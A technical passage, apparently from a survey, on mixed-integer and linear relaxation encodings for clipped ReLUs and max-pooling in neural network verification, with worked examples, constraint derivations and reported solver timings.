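An encoder can use the standard ReLU constraints for max(v, 0) and add the rest of the activation function as a linear equation, whatever the slopes. It should still compute bounds on the whole function directly, because bounding the terms separately can give looser bounds when they partly cancel. For example, |v| = −v + 2·max(v, 0) lies in [0, 3] when v is between −2 and 3, but interval arithmetic on the two terms gives [−3, 8].

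### Clipped ReLU

A clipped ReLU also has an upper limit M:

y = min(max(v, 0), M).

It has three pieces: 0 for v ≤ 0, v between 0 and M, and M above that. The hard tanh, which limits its input to the range from −1 to 1, has the same shape. Plate and colleagues encode the clipped ReLU with two binary variables. If l < 0 and u > M, their constraints reduce to

- M·z2 ≤ y ≤ M·z1
- y ≤ v − l(1 − z1)
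- y ≥ v − (u − M)·z2

If z1 = z2 = 0, then y = 0 and v ≤ 0. If z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, then y = v and 0 ≤ v ≤ M. If z1 = z2 = 1, then y = M and v ≥ M. The combination z1 = 0 and z2 = 1 is impossible because it would require M ≤ y ≤ 0.

Bounds can remove one or both binary variables. If u ≤ M, the upper limit never applies and the unit is an ordinary ReLU. If l ≥ 0 and u > M, only z2 remains. If l ≥ M, the output is constant, and the encoder can delete the unit as it would an inactive ReLU.

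For l = −2, u = 3 and M = 1, the relaxation allows y to be as high as 0.67 at v = 0, where the true output is 0, and as low as 0.33 at v = 1, where the true output is 1. The relaxation is the convex hull of the function's graph. Both binary variables are 0 or 1 at every corner of the relaxation, so the formulation is ideal for a single-variable input.

Dai and colleagues instead build the clipping function from two nested ReLUs, which for limits 0 and M gives

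y = M − max(M − max(v, 0), 0).

This also uses two binary variables, but its relaxation is looser. In the same example, the inner ReLU can be as high as 1.2 at v = 0, so y can reach 1 instead of 0.67.

Like the leaky ReLU, the clipped ReLU needs extra inequalities for an ideal formulation when its input is a weighted sum. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) gives a method for finding violated inequalities for staircase functions, in which every piece has slope 0 or the same slope s. The clipped ReLU is a staircase function with slopes 0, 1 and 0. For n inputs and k pieces, the method takes time proportional to n·log n + max(k, n). It uses one selector per piece, so three for a clipped ReLU, although any two determine the third because the selectors sum to 1. The paper also extends the method to general piecewise linear activations.

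### Measured solving times

Plate and colleagues compared plain and clipped ReLUs in 1,080 small networks. A third of the networks used plain ReLUs, a third used ReLUs clipped at 2, and a third used ReLUs clipped at 5. Each network had two inputs and one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 units, and approximated one of three standard test functions. The solver Gurobi had 300 seconds to minimize each network's output.

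Clipping stops bounds from growing with every layer. The average distance between l and u fell to about 41% of its plain-ReLU value with clipping at 2, and to 56% with clipping at 5. On problems that the solver finished both with and without clipping, solving time fell by only 7% and 3%, respectively. The number of problems solved hardly changed. Plate and colleagues suggest that the extra binary variables and slightly more linear regions offset most of the benefit of smaller constants.

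Training with ℓ1 regularization, which penalizes large weights, had a much larger effect. It cut the average solving time to between 3% and 28% of its original value, depending on the strength of the penalty, but strong penalties made the networks less accurate.

Measured comparisons between leaky and plain ReLU networks are hard to find. Anderson and colleagues timed only plain ReLU networks, and Dai and colleagues timed only leaky ones. The largest task in Dai and colleagues' paper, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, used three networks with hidden layers of 8 to 16 units. Training that repeatedly solved MILPs took 65.7 hours on average, and they identify the MILPs as the bottleneck.

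If a ReLU network and a leaky ReLU network have the same number of unstable units and similar bounds, their encodings give little reason to expect one to be much harder to verify, since both use the same number of binary variables and their relaxation gaps differ only by the factor 1 − α. But training with leaky ReLUs produces different weights, which may leave more or fewer units unstable.

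## Max-pooling as a choice among inputs

A max-pooling unit computes y = max(x1, …, xm). Each convolution filter produces a grid of values called a feature map, and the unit's inputs usually come from a small square window of that map, such as 2×2 or 3×3. Global max-pooling takes the maximum over the whole map. Pooling shrinks the map and has no parameters to train, as Aftabi, Moradi and Mahroo note in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024).

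Max-pooling was an important part of the first deep networks to lead in image classification, but modern vision networks have few or no max-pooling layers, according to Matoba et al. (2023). The standard ResNet-18 has one, shortly after its first convolution.

### One selector per input

Suppose each input x_i has bounds l_i and u_i, and let U_i be the largest upper bound among the *other* inputs. Each input has a selector a_i, which is 1 if x_i supplies the output:

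- y ≥ x_i for every i
- y ≤ x_i + (U_i − l_i)(1 − a_i) for every i
- a_1 + … + a_m = 1

Exactly one selector, a_k, equals 1, so its upper limit on y becomes y ≤ x_k. Together with y ≥ x_k, this gives y = x_k. Since y is also at least every other input, x_k must be the maximum, so every solution has the correct output.

The constraints must also allow every correct output. For any inputs within their bounds, let x_k be the largest, and set y = x_k and a_k = 1. For any other input x_i, the upper limit on y is x_i + U_i − l_i. Since x_i ≥ l_i, this limit is at least U_i, which is at least u_k and therefore at least y, so it doesn't exclude the correct output.

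If two inputs tie for the largest value, either selector can be 1, and y is the same. Ties don't affect correctness, but they mean that several selector assignments can represent the same behaviour of the network. They are common when a ReLU comes before the pooling, because several inputs in a window are often exactly 0.

### Constants in different versions

Tjeng and colleagues use the constants above. The appendix of *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) instead uses U_max − l_i, where U_max is one upper bound shared by all the inputs. FICO, which makes the Xpress solver, gives the same formula in its general modelling guide. Aftabi and colleagues also use it and credit it to several papers, the earliest by Cheng and colleagues in 2017. One of those papers, by Anderson and colleagues, actually uses tighter constants.

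The two formulas differ only for the input with the highest upper bound. In a window whose four inputs have the ranges below, x3 can never be the maximum because it is at most 1.5 and x1 is at least 2, so the encoder can leave x3 out.

| Input | Range | Constant, Tjeng and colleagues | Constant, Bunel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | [2, 5] | 4 − 2 = 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| x2 | [1, 4] | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
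| x3 | [0, 1.5] | left out | left out |
| x4 | [−1, 3] | 5 − (−1) = 6 | 5 − (−1) = 6 |

If the inputs vary independently, none of the constants 2, 4 and 6 can be smaller. For example, x1 can be 2 while x2 is 4, and y then exceeds x1 by exactly 2.

To see how much the constants matter, put every input at its lower bound. The true output is 2. In the LP relaxation, the upper limit for x_i requires a_i ≤ 1 − (y − x_i)/M_i, where M_i is its constant. The three selectors have to sum to 1, so y must satisfy

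(y − 2)/2 + (y − 1)/4 + (y + 1)/6 ≤ 2,

which gives y ≤ 3.36. With a constant of 3 for x1 instead of 2, the limit is 3.67. Keeping x3 as well, with a constant of 5, raises it to 3.95. These constants use only the range of each input. Anderson and colleagues derive tighter constraints from the weights when the inputs are weighted sums of the same values.

Missing bounds cause a more serious problem. GAMSPy, a modelling tool, computes the constants for max-pooling from the input bounds if there are any and otherwise uses 1000, according to its documentation, *NN Formulations (ReLU, Conv2d…)*. In the example above, a constant of 1000 for all four inputs would let the relaxation reach about 750 where the true output is 2. If the largest input could exceed another by more than 1000, the constraints would also exclude real behaviour of the network, possibly including counterexamples.

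### Removing inputs that cannot win

An encoder can drop an input x_i if its upper bound u_i is no higher than the lower bound of some other input, because that other input is then always at least as large. This removes the selector and both constraints for x_i. If only one input remains, y equals that input and the unit needs no binary variable, much like a stable ReLU.

As Tjeng and colleagues state it, the rule removes every input whose upper bound is at most the largest lower bound. If the four inputs come from inactive ReLUs, each has the range [0, 0], and the rule taken literally would remove all four. The encoder should therefore set aside one input that has the largest lower bound before applying the rule to the others. The pseudocode in the same paper avoids the problem by requiring the upper bound to be strictly lower, but in this example it keeps all four inputs even though the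 unit always outputs 0.

That pseudocode also reduces the time spent computing bounds. It applies the bounding methods from fastest to slowest and keeps track of the largest lower bound found so far. Before it applies a method to an input, it checks whether the input's best upper bound is below this lower bound. If so, it removes the input and stops tightening its bounds.

Suppose interval arithmetic gives the four inputs of the example the looser ranges [1.5, 5.5], [0.5, 4.5], [−0.5, 1.8] and [−1.5, 3.5]. The largest lower bound is 1.5, which is below x3's upper bound of 1.8, so x3 can't be dropped yet. The procedure then tightens the ranges with linear programming, which takes two linear programs per input. It tightens x1 to [2, 5], which raises the largest lower bound to 2, and x2 to [1, 4]. Since x3's upper bound of 1.8 is now below 2, the procedure drops x3 without solving its two programs.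 Tightening x4 brings the total to six linear programs instead of eight.

The order of the inputs matters. If x3 came before x1, the procedure would tighten x3 to [0, 1.5] before finding that x1 is at least 2. It would also return x3 as a possible maximum, because it makes no comparison after the last method has run. An implementation can avoid both problems by starting with the inputs that have the highest lower bounds and repeating the comparison at the end.

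Comparing ranges misses some inputs that are never the sole maximum. Suppose the three inputs are h, −h and the constant 0, where h lies between −1 and 1. Neither h nor −h is always at least 0, but the larger of the two is, so the constant is unnecessary. Anderson and colleagues give a test that detects this case. For each input, a linear program maximizes the smallest margin by which that input exceeds the others. For the constant 0, this margin is the smaller of −h and h, so its maximum is 0 and the encoder can drop the input. The test takes one linear program per input. After each removal, the encoder has to test the remaining inputs against each other, since otherwise two identical inputs would both be dropped.

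### When a maximum needs binary variables

The condition y ≥ max(x1, …, xm) is the same as the m linear constraints y ≥ x_i, which need no binary variables. The condition y ≤ max(x1, …, xm) means that y is at most x1, or at most x2, and so on, and selectors express this "or".

Which of the two conditions matters depends on whether the solver minimizes or maximizes y. Let y = max(h, 1 − h) for h between 0 and 1. Minimizing y subject to y ≥ h and y ≥ 1 − h gives 0.5 at h = 0.5, which is correct. Maximizing y under the same constraints is unbounded, because no constraint limits y from above. One could instead maximize h and 1 − h separately and take the larger result, which is 1. This takes m linear programs for one unit with m inputs, but for n pooling units with four inputs each, there are up to 4^n combinations of which input is largest in each unit, and a branch-and-bound search is needed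 to avoid trying them all.

The solver maximizes the margin, so if raising y can never raise the margin, the encoder can leave out the upper limits on y and the selectors, just as y2 in the toy network needed no binary variable.

A pooling layer inside a network rarely meets this condition. Its outputs go into another convolution, whose filters usually weight the same value positively in some units and negatively in others. Setting y too high or too low may therefore improve the solver's objective, so the encoding has to rule out both.

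The *Core Operations* documentation for MIPVerify, the software by Tjeng and colleagues, lists both `maximum` and a separate `maximum_ge`. According to the documentation, `abs_ge`, the corresponding one-sided absolute value, is only for use when minimizing the output. If a one-sided maximum is used in the wrong place, the solver could return counterexamples that the network cannot produce and would fail to prove many true properties, but it would not produce a false proof.

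### Merging a ReLU with the pooling after it

Many convolutional networks apply a ReLU to every value before pooling. The usual encoding of a 2×2 window then has up to four binary variables for the ReLUs and four selectors for the maximum. But the largest of several ReLU outputs is simply the largest input, or 0 if all inputs are negative:

max(max(x1, 0), …, max(x4, 0)) = max(0, x1, …, x4).

The encoder can therefore skip the ReLUs and encode one maximum over five alternatives, which takes five selectors instead of eight binary variables. Anderson and colleagues' general theory for a maximum of affine functions covers this case, since the constant 0 is an affine function. The encoder could save a binary variable in any maximum by replacing one selector with 1 minus the sum of the others, which is why a single ReLU needs only one binary variable.

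Suppose the values before the ReLUs have the ranges [−2, 3], [−1, 4], [−3, 1] and [−4, −1]. The fourth is always below 0 and drops out. With a_0 as the selector of the constant 0, the merged encoding is

- y ≥ 0, y ≥ x1, y ≥ x2, y ≥ x3
- y ≤ 4(1 − a_0)
- y ≤ x1 + 6(1 − a_1)
- y ≤ x2 + 4(1 − a_2)
- y ≤ x3 + 7(1 − a_3)
- a_0 + a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 1

This takes four binary variables. Encoding the layers separately would take six, three for the unstable ReLUs and three for the maximum.

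If some input is always positive, the constant 0 cannot be the maximum and needs no selector, as in the earlier window with ranges [2, 5], [1, 4], [0, 1.5] and [−1, 3]. If ReLUs came before that pooling unit, the one for x4 would be unstable, and encoding it separately would require a binary variable. The merged encoding does not need this variable, since x4 can be the maximum only when it is at least 2.

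Merging can also tighten the relaxation. For example, if four inputs that can each range from −1 to 1 are all set to −1, the true output is 0. The relaxation allows y to reach 0.75 with separate layers, but only 0.67 with the merged encoding.

Merging saves these binary variables only if nothing else in the network uses the ReLU outputs. If a skip connection starts between the ReLU and the pooling, the program must still encode the ReLUs, and merging would add an alternative to the maximum without removing any binary variables. In ResNet-18, the first skip connection starts after the pooling, so the condition holds.

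The same idea works for any activation function that never decreases, because applying such a function before or after taking the maximum gives the same result. For a leaky ReLU with a positive slope, the encoder can take the maximum of the four inputs and then apply one leaky ReLU. This uses five binary variables (four selectors and one for the leaky ReLU) instead of eight. The idea fails for the absolute value, where the inputs −3 and 1 give 3 if the absolute value is applied first and 1 if the maximum is taken first.

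### Counting binary variables in a whole layer

How much merging saves depends on how much the windows overlap. With 2×2 windows and a stride (the distance between neighbouring windows) of 2, each ReLU output belongs to exactly one window. With 3×3 windows and a stride of 2, neighbouring windows share a row or column, and with a stride of 1 almost every position starts a new window.

The table gives the number of binary variables per 100 ReLUs, ignoring the edges of the map and assuming that all ReLUs are unstable and that bounds rule out no input. The last column uses the smallest possible number of binary variables for each merged maximum.

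| Window | Stride | Pooling units | ReLUs and pooling separate | Merged | Merged, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 2 | 25 | 200 | 125 | 75 |
| 3×3 | 2 | 25 | 325 | 250 | 100 |
| 2×2 | 1 | 100 | 500 | 500 | 300 |
| 3×3 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 400 |

Merging removes one binary variable per unstable ReLU and adds a selector for the constant 0 to each pooling unit. It therefore saves no binary variables when there are as many pooling units as ReLUs.

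Merging ReLUs into max-pooling can increase the number of binary variables when windows overlap. For example, one unstable ReLU may belong to four windows in which all other ReLUs are inactive. Encoded separately, the ReLU needs one binary variable, and all four pooling units copy its output. After merging, each of the four units is a separate maximum of 0 and the same input, so the program needs at least four binary variables. An encoder with access to the bounds can count the binary variables in both versions and use the version with fewer.

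The pooling layer of ResNet-18 has 3×3 windows with a stride of 2. For a standard 224×224-pixel image, it receives 64 maps of 112×112 values, or about 803,000 ReLU outputs, and has about 201,000 pooling units. If bounds ruled out no choices, separate encodings would need about 2.6 million binary variables and merged ones about 2.0 million. A MILP of such a layer is realistic only if the bounds settle nearly all of these choices in advance.

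At the edges of a feature map, some windows extend into padding. Standard deep-learning libraries ignore the padded positions in max-pooling, so these windows have fewer inputs. An encoder that treated the padding as zeros would still be correct after a ReLU, whose outputs are never negative. Without a ReLU, it would give 0 instead of the true maximum for any of these windows whose inputs are all negative.

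### Encodings with a logarithmic number of binary variables

Selectors use one binary variable per alternative, although two binary variables already have four combinations of values. For a window of four inputs, let b and c be binary variables and give each input one combination. With M_i again as the constant for x_i, the upper limits are

- y ≤ x1 + M1(b + c)
- y ≤ x2 + M2(1 − b + c)
- y ≤ x3 + M3(1 + b − c)
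- y ≤ x4 + M4(2 − b − c)

If b = 1 and c = 0, for example, the second limit becomes y ≤ x2 and the others do not restrict y. In general, m inputs need ⌈log₂ m⌉ binary variables, so a 2×2 window needs two and a 3×3 window needs four.

No encoding of the maximum of m inputs can use fewer than ⌈log₂ m⌉ binary variables. Once the binary variables are fixed, the remaining constraints are linear, so the midpoint of two solutions with the same binary values is also a solution. Suppose only x1 is largest in one solution and only x2 is largest in another. At their midpoint, y is the average of the two outputs, which is higher than the maximum of the averaged inputs, so the midpoint is not a valid solution. The two solutions therefore need different binary values, and m inputs need at least m combinations. *A mixed-integer branching approach for very small formulations of disjunctive constraints* (2017)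 gives the same logarithmic bound for a broad class of "or" constraints.

The simple encoding above has a weak relaxation. At b = c = 0.5, the factors in all four limits equal 1, so all four are fully switched off. Selectors prevent this because they must sum to 1. In the earlier example with the three remaining inputs at their lower bounds, the relaxation can reach y = 4 with two binary variables, but only 3.36 with selectors.

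Huchette and Vielma (2016), in *A combinatorial approach for small and strong formulations of disjunctive constraints*, build ideal formulations with few binary variables for several kinds of constraint, such as piecewise linear functions on a grid. They report that earlier logarithmic formulations were by far the fastest on many of the problems they had been applied to. However, those problems were not pooling layers and had a structure that suits this approach.

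*Modeling Combinatorial Disjunctive Constraints via Junction Trees* (2022) gives an ideal formulation for a general choice among alternatives. It uses a logarithmic number of binary variables but needs extra continuous variables. Their number is the sum of the corner points of each alternative, minus the number of distinct corner points. For four inputs between 0 and 1, the region where a given input is largest has 9 corners. The four regions have 36 corners in total, of which 16 are distinct, so the formulation adds 20 continuous variables and reduces the binary variables from four to two. For nine such inputs, each region has 257 corners and 512 are distinct overall, so the formulation adds 1,801 continuous variables for a single pooling unit and reduces the binary variables from nine to four.

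The two kinds of encoding also lead to different searches. Setting a selector to 1 determines which input in the window is the maximum, but setting it to 0 rules out only one input. Fixing b in the logarithmic encoding always leaves two of the four inputs as candidates for the maximum. A specialized verifier can instead split a pooling unit into one case per input, as the early verifier Planet does according to Bunel and colleagues.

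## Tighter formulations of a maximum

The selector encoding gives the correct maximum when every selector is 0 or 1, but its LP relaxation can be far off. For example, if four inputs with bounds 0 and 1 are all 0 and every selector is 1/4, each upper limit y ≤ x_i + (1 − a_i) becomes y ≤ 0.75, so the relaxation allows y = 0.75 when the true maximum is 0. The error grows with the window size and is 8/9 (about 0.89) for the nine inputs of a 3×3 window.

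One more inequality removes the error:

y ≤ x1 + x2 + x3 + x4.

This bound is valid because the inputs are nonnegative, so the largest cannot exceed their sum. At the point above, it gives y ≤ 0.

### Inequalities for independent inputs

For inputs with arbitrary lower bounds, the corresponding inequality is

y ≤ (x1 − l1) + … + (xm − lm) + max(l1, …, lm).

The output y of a max-pooling unit with inputs x_i ≥ l_i satisfies y ≤ max_i l_i + Σ_i (x_i − l_i). If x_k is the largest input, then y = l_k + (x_k − l_k). Here l_k is at most the largest lower bound, and x_k − l_k is one of the terms in the sum, none of which is negative. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) uses this inequality together with y ≥ x_i as the entire relaxation of the unit. The relaxation has no selectors because Ehlers' verifier branches on the inputs directly.

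Ehlers describes these constraints as the tightest linear ones possible, which is true if only lower bounds on the inputs are known. When upper bounds are also known, tighter constraints are easy to find. For example, if four inputs between 0 and 1 all equal 1, the inequality allows y = 4, although y can never exceed 1.

Anderson and colleagues give a family of inequalities that uses both kinds of bound and the selectors. For two inputs there are four upper limits:

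- y ≤ x1 + (u2 − l1)·a2
- y ≤ x2 + (u1 − l2)·a1
- y ≤ (x1 − l1·a2) + (x2 − l2·a1)
- y ≤ u1·a1 + u2·a2

The first two are the big-M constraints of the selector encoding, since a2 = 1 − a1. The third limits y by the sum of the inputs, and the fourth limits it by a selector-weighted average of the upper bounds.

In all four, each input contributes either x_i − l_i·(1 − a_i) or u_i·a_i, and every combination of these choices gives a valid inequality. When a_k = 1 and the other selectors are 0, the selected input contributes x_k or u_k, both of which are at least x_k. Every other input contributes x_i − l_i or 0, neither of which is negative. The total is therefore at least x_k, which is the correct output.

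Choosing the first option for every input gives

y ≤ (x1 − l1) + … + (xm − lm) + l1·a1 + … + lm·am.

The last part is an average of the lower bounds, so it is at most the largest of them. Replacing it with the largest lower bound gives Ehlers' inequality, which is therefore a weakened form of one of the family's inequalities.

A 2×2 window has 2⁴ = 16 of these inequalities, few enough to list in full, while a 3×3 window has 2⁹ = 512. The inequalities and the lower bounds y ≥ x_i together make the formulation sharp when the inputs vary independently.

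A sharp formulation can still be far from the true maximum at some points. For example, if two inputs range from 0 to 1 and both equal 0.5, it allows y = 1, although the true maximum is 0.5. Only branching can exclude this value. Every linear relaxation allows it because the point (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the maximum is 1 at both.

### A separate constant for each rival

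An encoder that does not want the whole family can still improve the big-M constraints without adding any. The usual upper limit for an input x_ℓ has a single constant, computed from the highest upper bound among its rivals. The improved version gives each rival k its own:

y ≤ x_ℓ + Σ_(k ≠ ℓ) (u_k − l_ℓ)·a_k.

For the earlier window, whose three remaining inputs have the ranges [2, 5], [1, 4] and [−1, 3], the limits are

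- y ≤ x1 + 2a2 + a4
- y ≤ x2 + 4a1 + 2a4
- y ≤ x4 + 6a1 + 5a2

The usual encoding has 2a2 + 2a4 in the first line, 4a1 + 4a4 in the second and 6a1 + 6a2 in the third. With every input at its lower bound, the true output is 2 and the usual relaxation reaches 3.36. Adding the first of the improved limits twice and the second once gives 3y ≤ 2x1 + x2 + 4(a1 + a2 + a4) = 9, so y is at most 3. The sum inequality lowers this to the exact value:

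y ≤ 0 + 2a1 + a2 − a4 ≤ 2.

With separate constants, the limits also adjust as the solver branches. If it sets a1 = 0, which rules out x1 as the maximum, the limit for x4 becomes y ≤ x4 + 5a2. The usual encoding keeps the constant 6 even though x1 is no longer a candidate.

If all the inputs have the same range, separate constants change nothing. In the example with four inputs between 0 and 1, the constants are all 1, and the relaxation still reaches 0.75.

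### Pooled values that depend on the same inputs

The values in a pooling window usually come from a convolution, so they are weighted sums of overlapping sets of inputs. An encoder that uses only their ranges ignores this. Consider

f1 = x1 + x2 and f2 = x1 − x2, with x1 and x2 between 0 and 1.

The range of f1 is [0, 2] and that of f2 is [−1, 1]. These ranges overlap, so comparing them doesn't rule out either f1 or f2 as the maximum. But f1 − f2 = 2·x2, which is never negative, so f2 never exceeds f1.

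Anderson and colleagues therefore compute each constant from the difference of two functions. The limit for f_ℓ is

y ≤ f_ℓ + Σ_(k ≠ ℓ) D_ℓk·a_k,

where D_ℓk is the maximum of f_k − f_ℓ over the input box. This takes little computation, because the difference is itself a weighted sum and interval arithmetic is exact for a weighted sum over a box. In the example, the maximum of f2 − f1 = −2·x2 is 0, so the first limit becomes y ≤ f1. With y ≥ f1, this gives y = f1 whatever the selectors are. Constants from the ranges give y ≤ f1 + a2 and y ≤ f2 + 3a1 instead, and at x1 = x2 = 0 these allow y = 0.75 where the true output is 0.

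Taking differences never makes a constant larger, and it reduces the constant more for smoothing filters than for filters that detect edges. A one-dimensional filter with weights (1, 1) produces the neighbouring values x1 + x2 and x2 + x3. For inputs between 0 and 1, the ranges of these values give a constant of 2. Their difference is x3 − x1, because x2 cancels, so the constant falls to 1. With weights (1, −1), the values are x1 − x2 and x2 − x3. Their difference is 2·x2 − x1 − x3, which has a maximum of 2, so the constant stays at 2.

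If a ReLU comes between the convolution and the pooling, the values being pooled are no longer affine functions of the inputs. Merging the ReLU and pooling layers, as in the previous section, turns the unit back into a maximum of affine functions.

In an appendix, Anderson and colleagues tighten the constants further by maximizing f_k − f_ℓ only over the inputs where f_k is the largest of all the functions. This restriction helps only with three or more functions, because the unrestricted difference may then peak at an input where a third function is higher. It takes one linear program for each ordered pair, or 12 for a 2×2 window and 72 for a 3×3 window, which they consider potentially practical. If a program is infeasible, f_k is never the maximum and the encoder can drop it. But ResNet-18 has roughly 201,000 pooling units, and 72 programs for each would total about 14 million.

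### One copy of the inputs for each alternative

A general method by the mathematician Egon Balas gives an ideal formulation for any choice among bounded sets of linear constraints. Applied to the maximum of m affine functions f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k, it gives each function its own copy c_k of the input vector:

- x = c_1 + … + c_m
- y = Σ_k (w_k·c_k + b_k·a_k)
- l·a_k ≤ c_k ≤ u·a_k for every k
- w_k·c_k + b_k·a_k ≥ w_j·c_k + b_j·a_k for every k and every j ≠ k
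- a_1 + … + a_m = 1

When a_k = 1, the third line forces every other copy to be zero. Then c_k equals x, the fourth line requires f_k to be the largest function at x, and y equals f_k(x).

Fractional selectors split x into copies c_k. Dividing c_k by its selector a_k gives a point in the input box at which f_k is the largest function. The relaxed solution is therefore an average of correct solutions, weighted by the selectors. A corner of the relaxation cannot be an average of other points, so at every corner one selector is 1 and the rest are 0, which makes the formulation ideal. In the example with four inputs equal to 0, the copies are non-negative and sum to zero, so every copy is zero and y is 0.

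The drawback is the number of variables. A 2×2 window whose four inputs are separate variables needs 16 copied values, and a 3×3 window needs 81. The formulation grows much faster if the copies contain the inputs of the preceding convolution. With 3×3 filters over 64 channels, the four values in a 2×2 window depend on a 4×4 patch in each channel, or 1,024 inputs. Merging the ReLU adds a fifth alternative, which brings the total to 5,120 continuous variables for one pooling unit. The encoder can use the first equation to eliminate one copy, which leaves 4,096 variables.

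Besides being large, formulations of this kind tend to perform worse than expected in branch-and-bound solvers based on the simplex method, which Anderson and colleagues describe as a common observation among specialists. The likely reason is degeneracy, where many different steps of the simplex method lead to the same corner and the solver makes little progress.

### Adding inequalities only when needed

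Anderson and colleagues first replace the fourth line above, which required f_k to be the largest function at its own copy, with the bounds y ≥ f_k(x). This does not change the highest y that the relaxation allows at a given x, because assigning part of x to a function that is not the largest there only lowers y. They then eliminate the copies, which leaves inequalities in only x, y and the selectors.

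To write these down, let w_ki be the weight of input x_i in f_k. For each input i and each function j, define

T_i(j) = w_ji·x_i + Σ_k a_k·max{(w_ki − w_ji)·l_i, (w_ki − w_ji)·u_i}.

Choosing one function j for each input gives the inequality

y ≤ Σ_i T_i(j) + Σ_k b_k·a_k.

If every input is assigned the same function, this is the big-M constraint with constants computed from differences. If the inputs are independent, it gives the 2^m inequalities from earlier.

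In the smoothing filter example, f1 = x1 + x2 and f2 = x2 + x3. At x1 = x3 = 0 and x2 = 1, the true output is 1, but constants from the ranges allow y = 2 and constants from differences allow y = 1.5. Choosing f1 or f2 gives x1 or a1, respectively, as the term for x1, and a2 or x3 as the term for x3. The term for x2 is x2 either way. Choosing f1 for x1 and f2 for x3 gives y ≤ x1 + x2 + x3, which is exact at this point.

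With n inputs and m functions there are up to m^n such inequalities. Even with a single channel, 16 inputs and five functions give about 153 billion. As with the leaky ReLU, the solver adds only the inequalities that its current solution violates. It finds the most violated one by picking, for each input, the function with the smallest T_i(j).

A direct implementation takes time proportional to n·m², because each of the m values of T_i(j) contains a sum over m functions. Sorting the weights of each input once in advance reduces this to n·m per search. For the pooling unit with 1,024 inputs and five functions, each search then takes on the order of 5,000 elementary steps.

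The resulting formulation is sharp for any number of affine functions over a box. It stays sharp after the solver fixes some of the selectors, which Anderson and colleagues call hereditary sharpness. It is also ideal for two functions, a case that includes the ReLU and the leaky ReLU.

With three or more functions, the formulation may not be ideal. Let x1 lie between 1 and 2, and x2 and x3 between 0 and 2. The relaxation has a corner at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1 and y = 1 with a2 = a3 = 1/2. The output is correct, but half the selection goes to x2 = 0, which cannot be the maximum because x1 is at least 1. As with Vielma's three-piece function, the solver may branch on these selectors unnecessarily.

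### Tests on ReLU networks

Anderson and colleagues ran their experiments only on ReLU networks, so they do not measure how much the max-pooling formulation helps. They do show how the same approach performs on a ReLU, which is a maximum of two functions. They tested two networks that classify digits, each with 692 ReLUs, and trained one of them with ℓ1 regularization. For each of 100 images per network, the solver Gurobi had 30 minutes on a single thread to find the highest margin for one randomly chosen rival class, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.1. The table gives the times in seconds, averaged with a variant of the geometric mean.

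| Formulation | Standard training | ℓ1 regularization |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M, adding violated inequalities | 174 | 9 |
| Big-M, with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 | 435 |
| One copy of the inputs per alternative | 890 | 1,120 |
| Big-M, without any cuts | 1,800 | 1,646 |

On the network with standard training, the plain big-M formulation ran out of time on 79 of the 100 images, and the formulation with copies ran out on 19. On the regularized network, the big-M formulation did better than the one with copies. About 73% of the regularized network's ReLUs were provably stable from their bounds, compared with 28% in the standard network. Adding violated inequalities was the fastest method on both networks, even though Gurobi's own cuts were switched off for it.

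These experiments used a 2017 version of Gurobi and small networks, so the times themselves are out of date. Pooling may also benefit from a tighter formulation. For a ReLU, the new inequalities help only when the input is a weighted sum, but the selector encoding of a maximum is loose even for independent inputs, so it has more room for improvement. However, modern solvers may find simple cuts such as the sum inequality themselves.

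Later work by some of the same researchers focused on other activations. In 2020, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues adapted the ReLU inequalities for use in faster verifiers based on bound propagation and linear programming. Anh-Nguyen and Huchette tested their extension on quantized networks, whose activations take only a few values. Huchette and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that most polyhedral results concern networks with only ReLUs.

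### Tighter limits in bound propagation

Verifiers based on linear bound propagation provide more direct evidence that the relaxation of max-pooling matters. They usually keep a single linear upper bound per unit, so they cannot combine several inequalities as a MILP does. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the linear upper bound with the smallest volume between it and the true maximum. A linear function's average over a box is its value at the centre, so this is the valid bound with the lowest value there.

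For the earlier window, their limit is

y ≤ 3 + (2/3)·(x1 − 2) + (1/3)·(x2 − 1).

At the centre of the box, this gives 4.5, while Ehlers' inequality gives 7. Ehlers' inequality is tighter when every input is at its lower bound, where it gives the exact value, 2, and the new limit gives 3. A MILP can include both.

The Ti-Lin method uses this limit inside existing verifiers. On an eight-layer digit classifier, the verifier DeepPoly proved 38.4% of the images robust with its original max-pooling limit and 77.8% with the new one, while the mean time rose from 30 to 42 seconds. The gain varied widely between networks, and on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network both versions proved 85.7% of the images robust.

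The best single limit also depends on the layer before the pooling. In *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) jointly minimize the volume for a ReLU and the max-pooling after it. Their limit is optimal for the pair if the verifier bounds each ReLU from above by a single line. According to the later paper on Ti-Lin, this advantage disappears once branching has made the ReLUs exact.

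### Several pooling units at once

Even ideal formulations of individual pooling units can miss relationships between their outputs. Suppose one-dimensional pooling has windows of three values and a stride of 1. At the edge of the map, the first window contains only h1 and h2, while the second contains h1, h2 and h3, so the second output y2 is never smaller than the first output y1. Let each value have bounds of 0 and 1. When all three values equal 0.5, sharp formulations of the two units allow y1 = 1 and y2 = 0.5. The inequality y1 ≤ y2 rules this out, but it involves both outputs, so no formulation of a single unit contains it.

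Multi-neuron relaxations generate such joint inequalities automatically. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) divides a layer into overlapping groups of typically three to five units and approximates the convex hull of each group's inputs and outputs. It splits the group's input region into parts on which every unit is linear, adds the outputs one at a time, and combines the parts with a polynomial-time approximate hull algorithm. The result may be slightly larger than the exact hull, but it never excludes values the network can produce.

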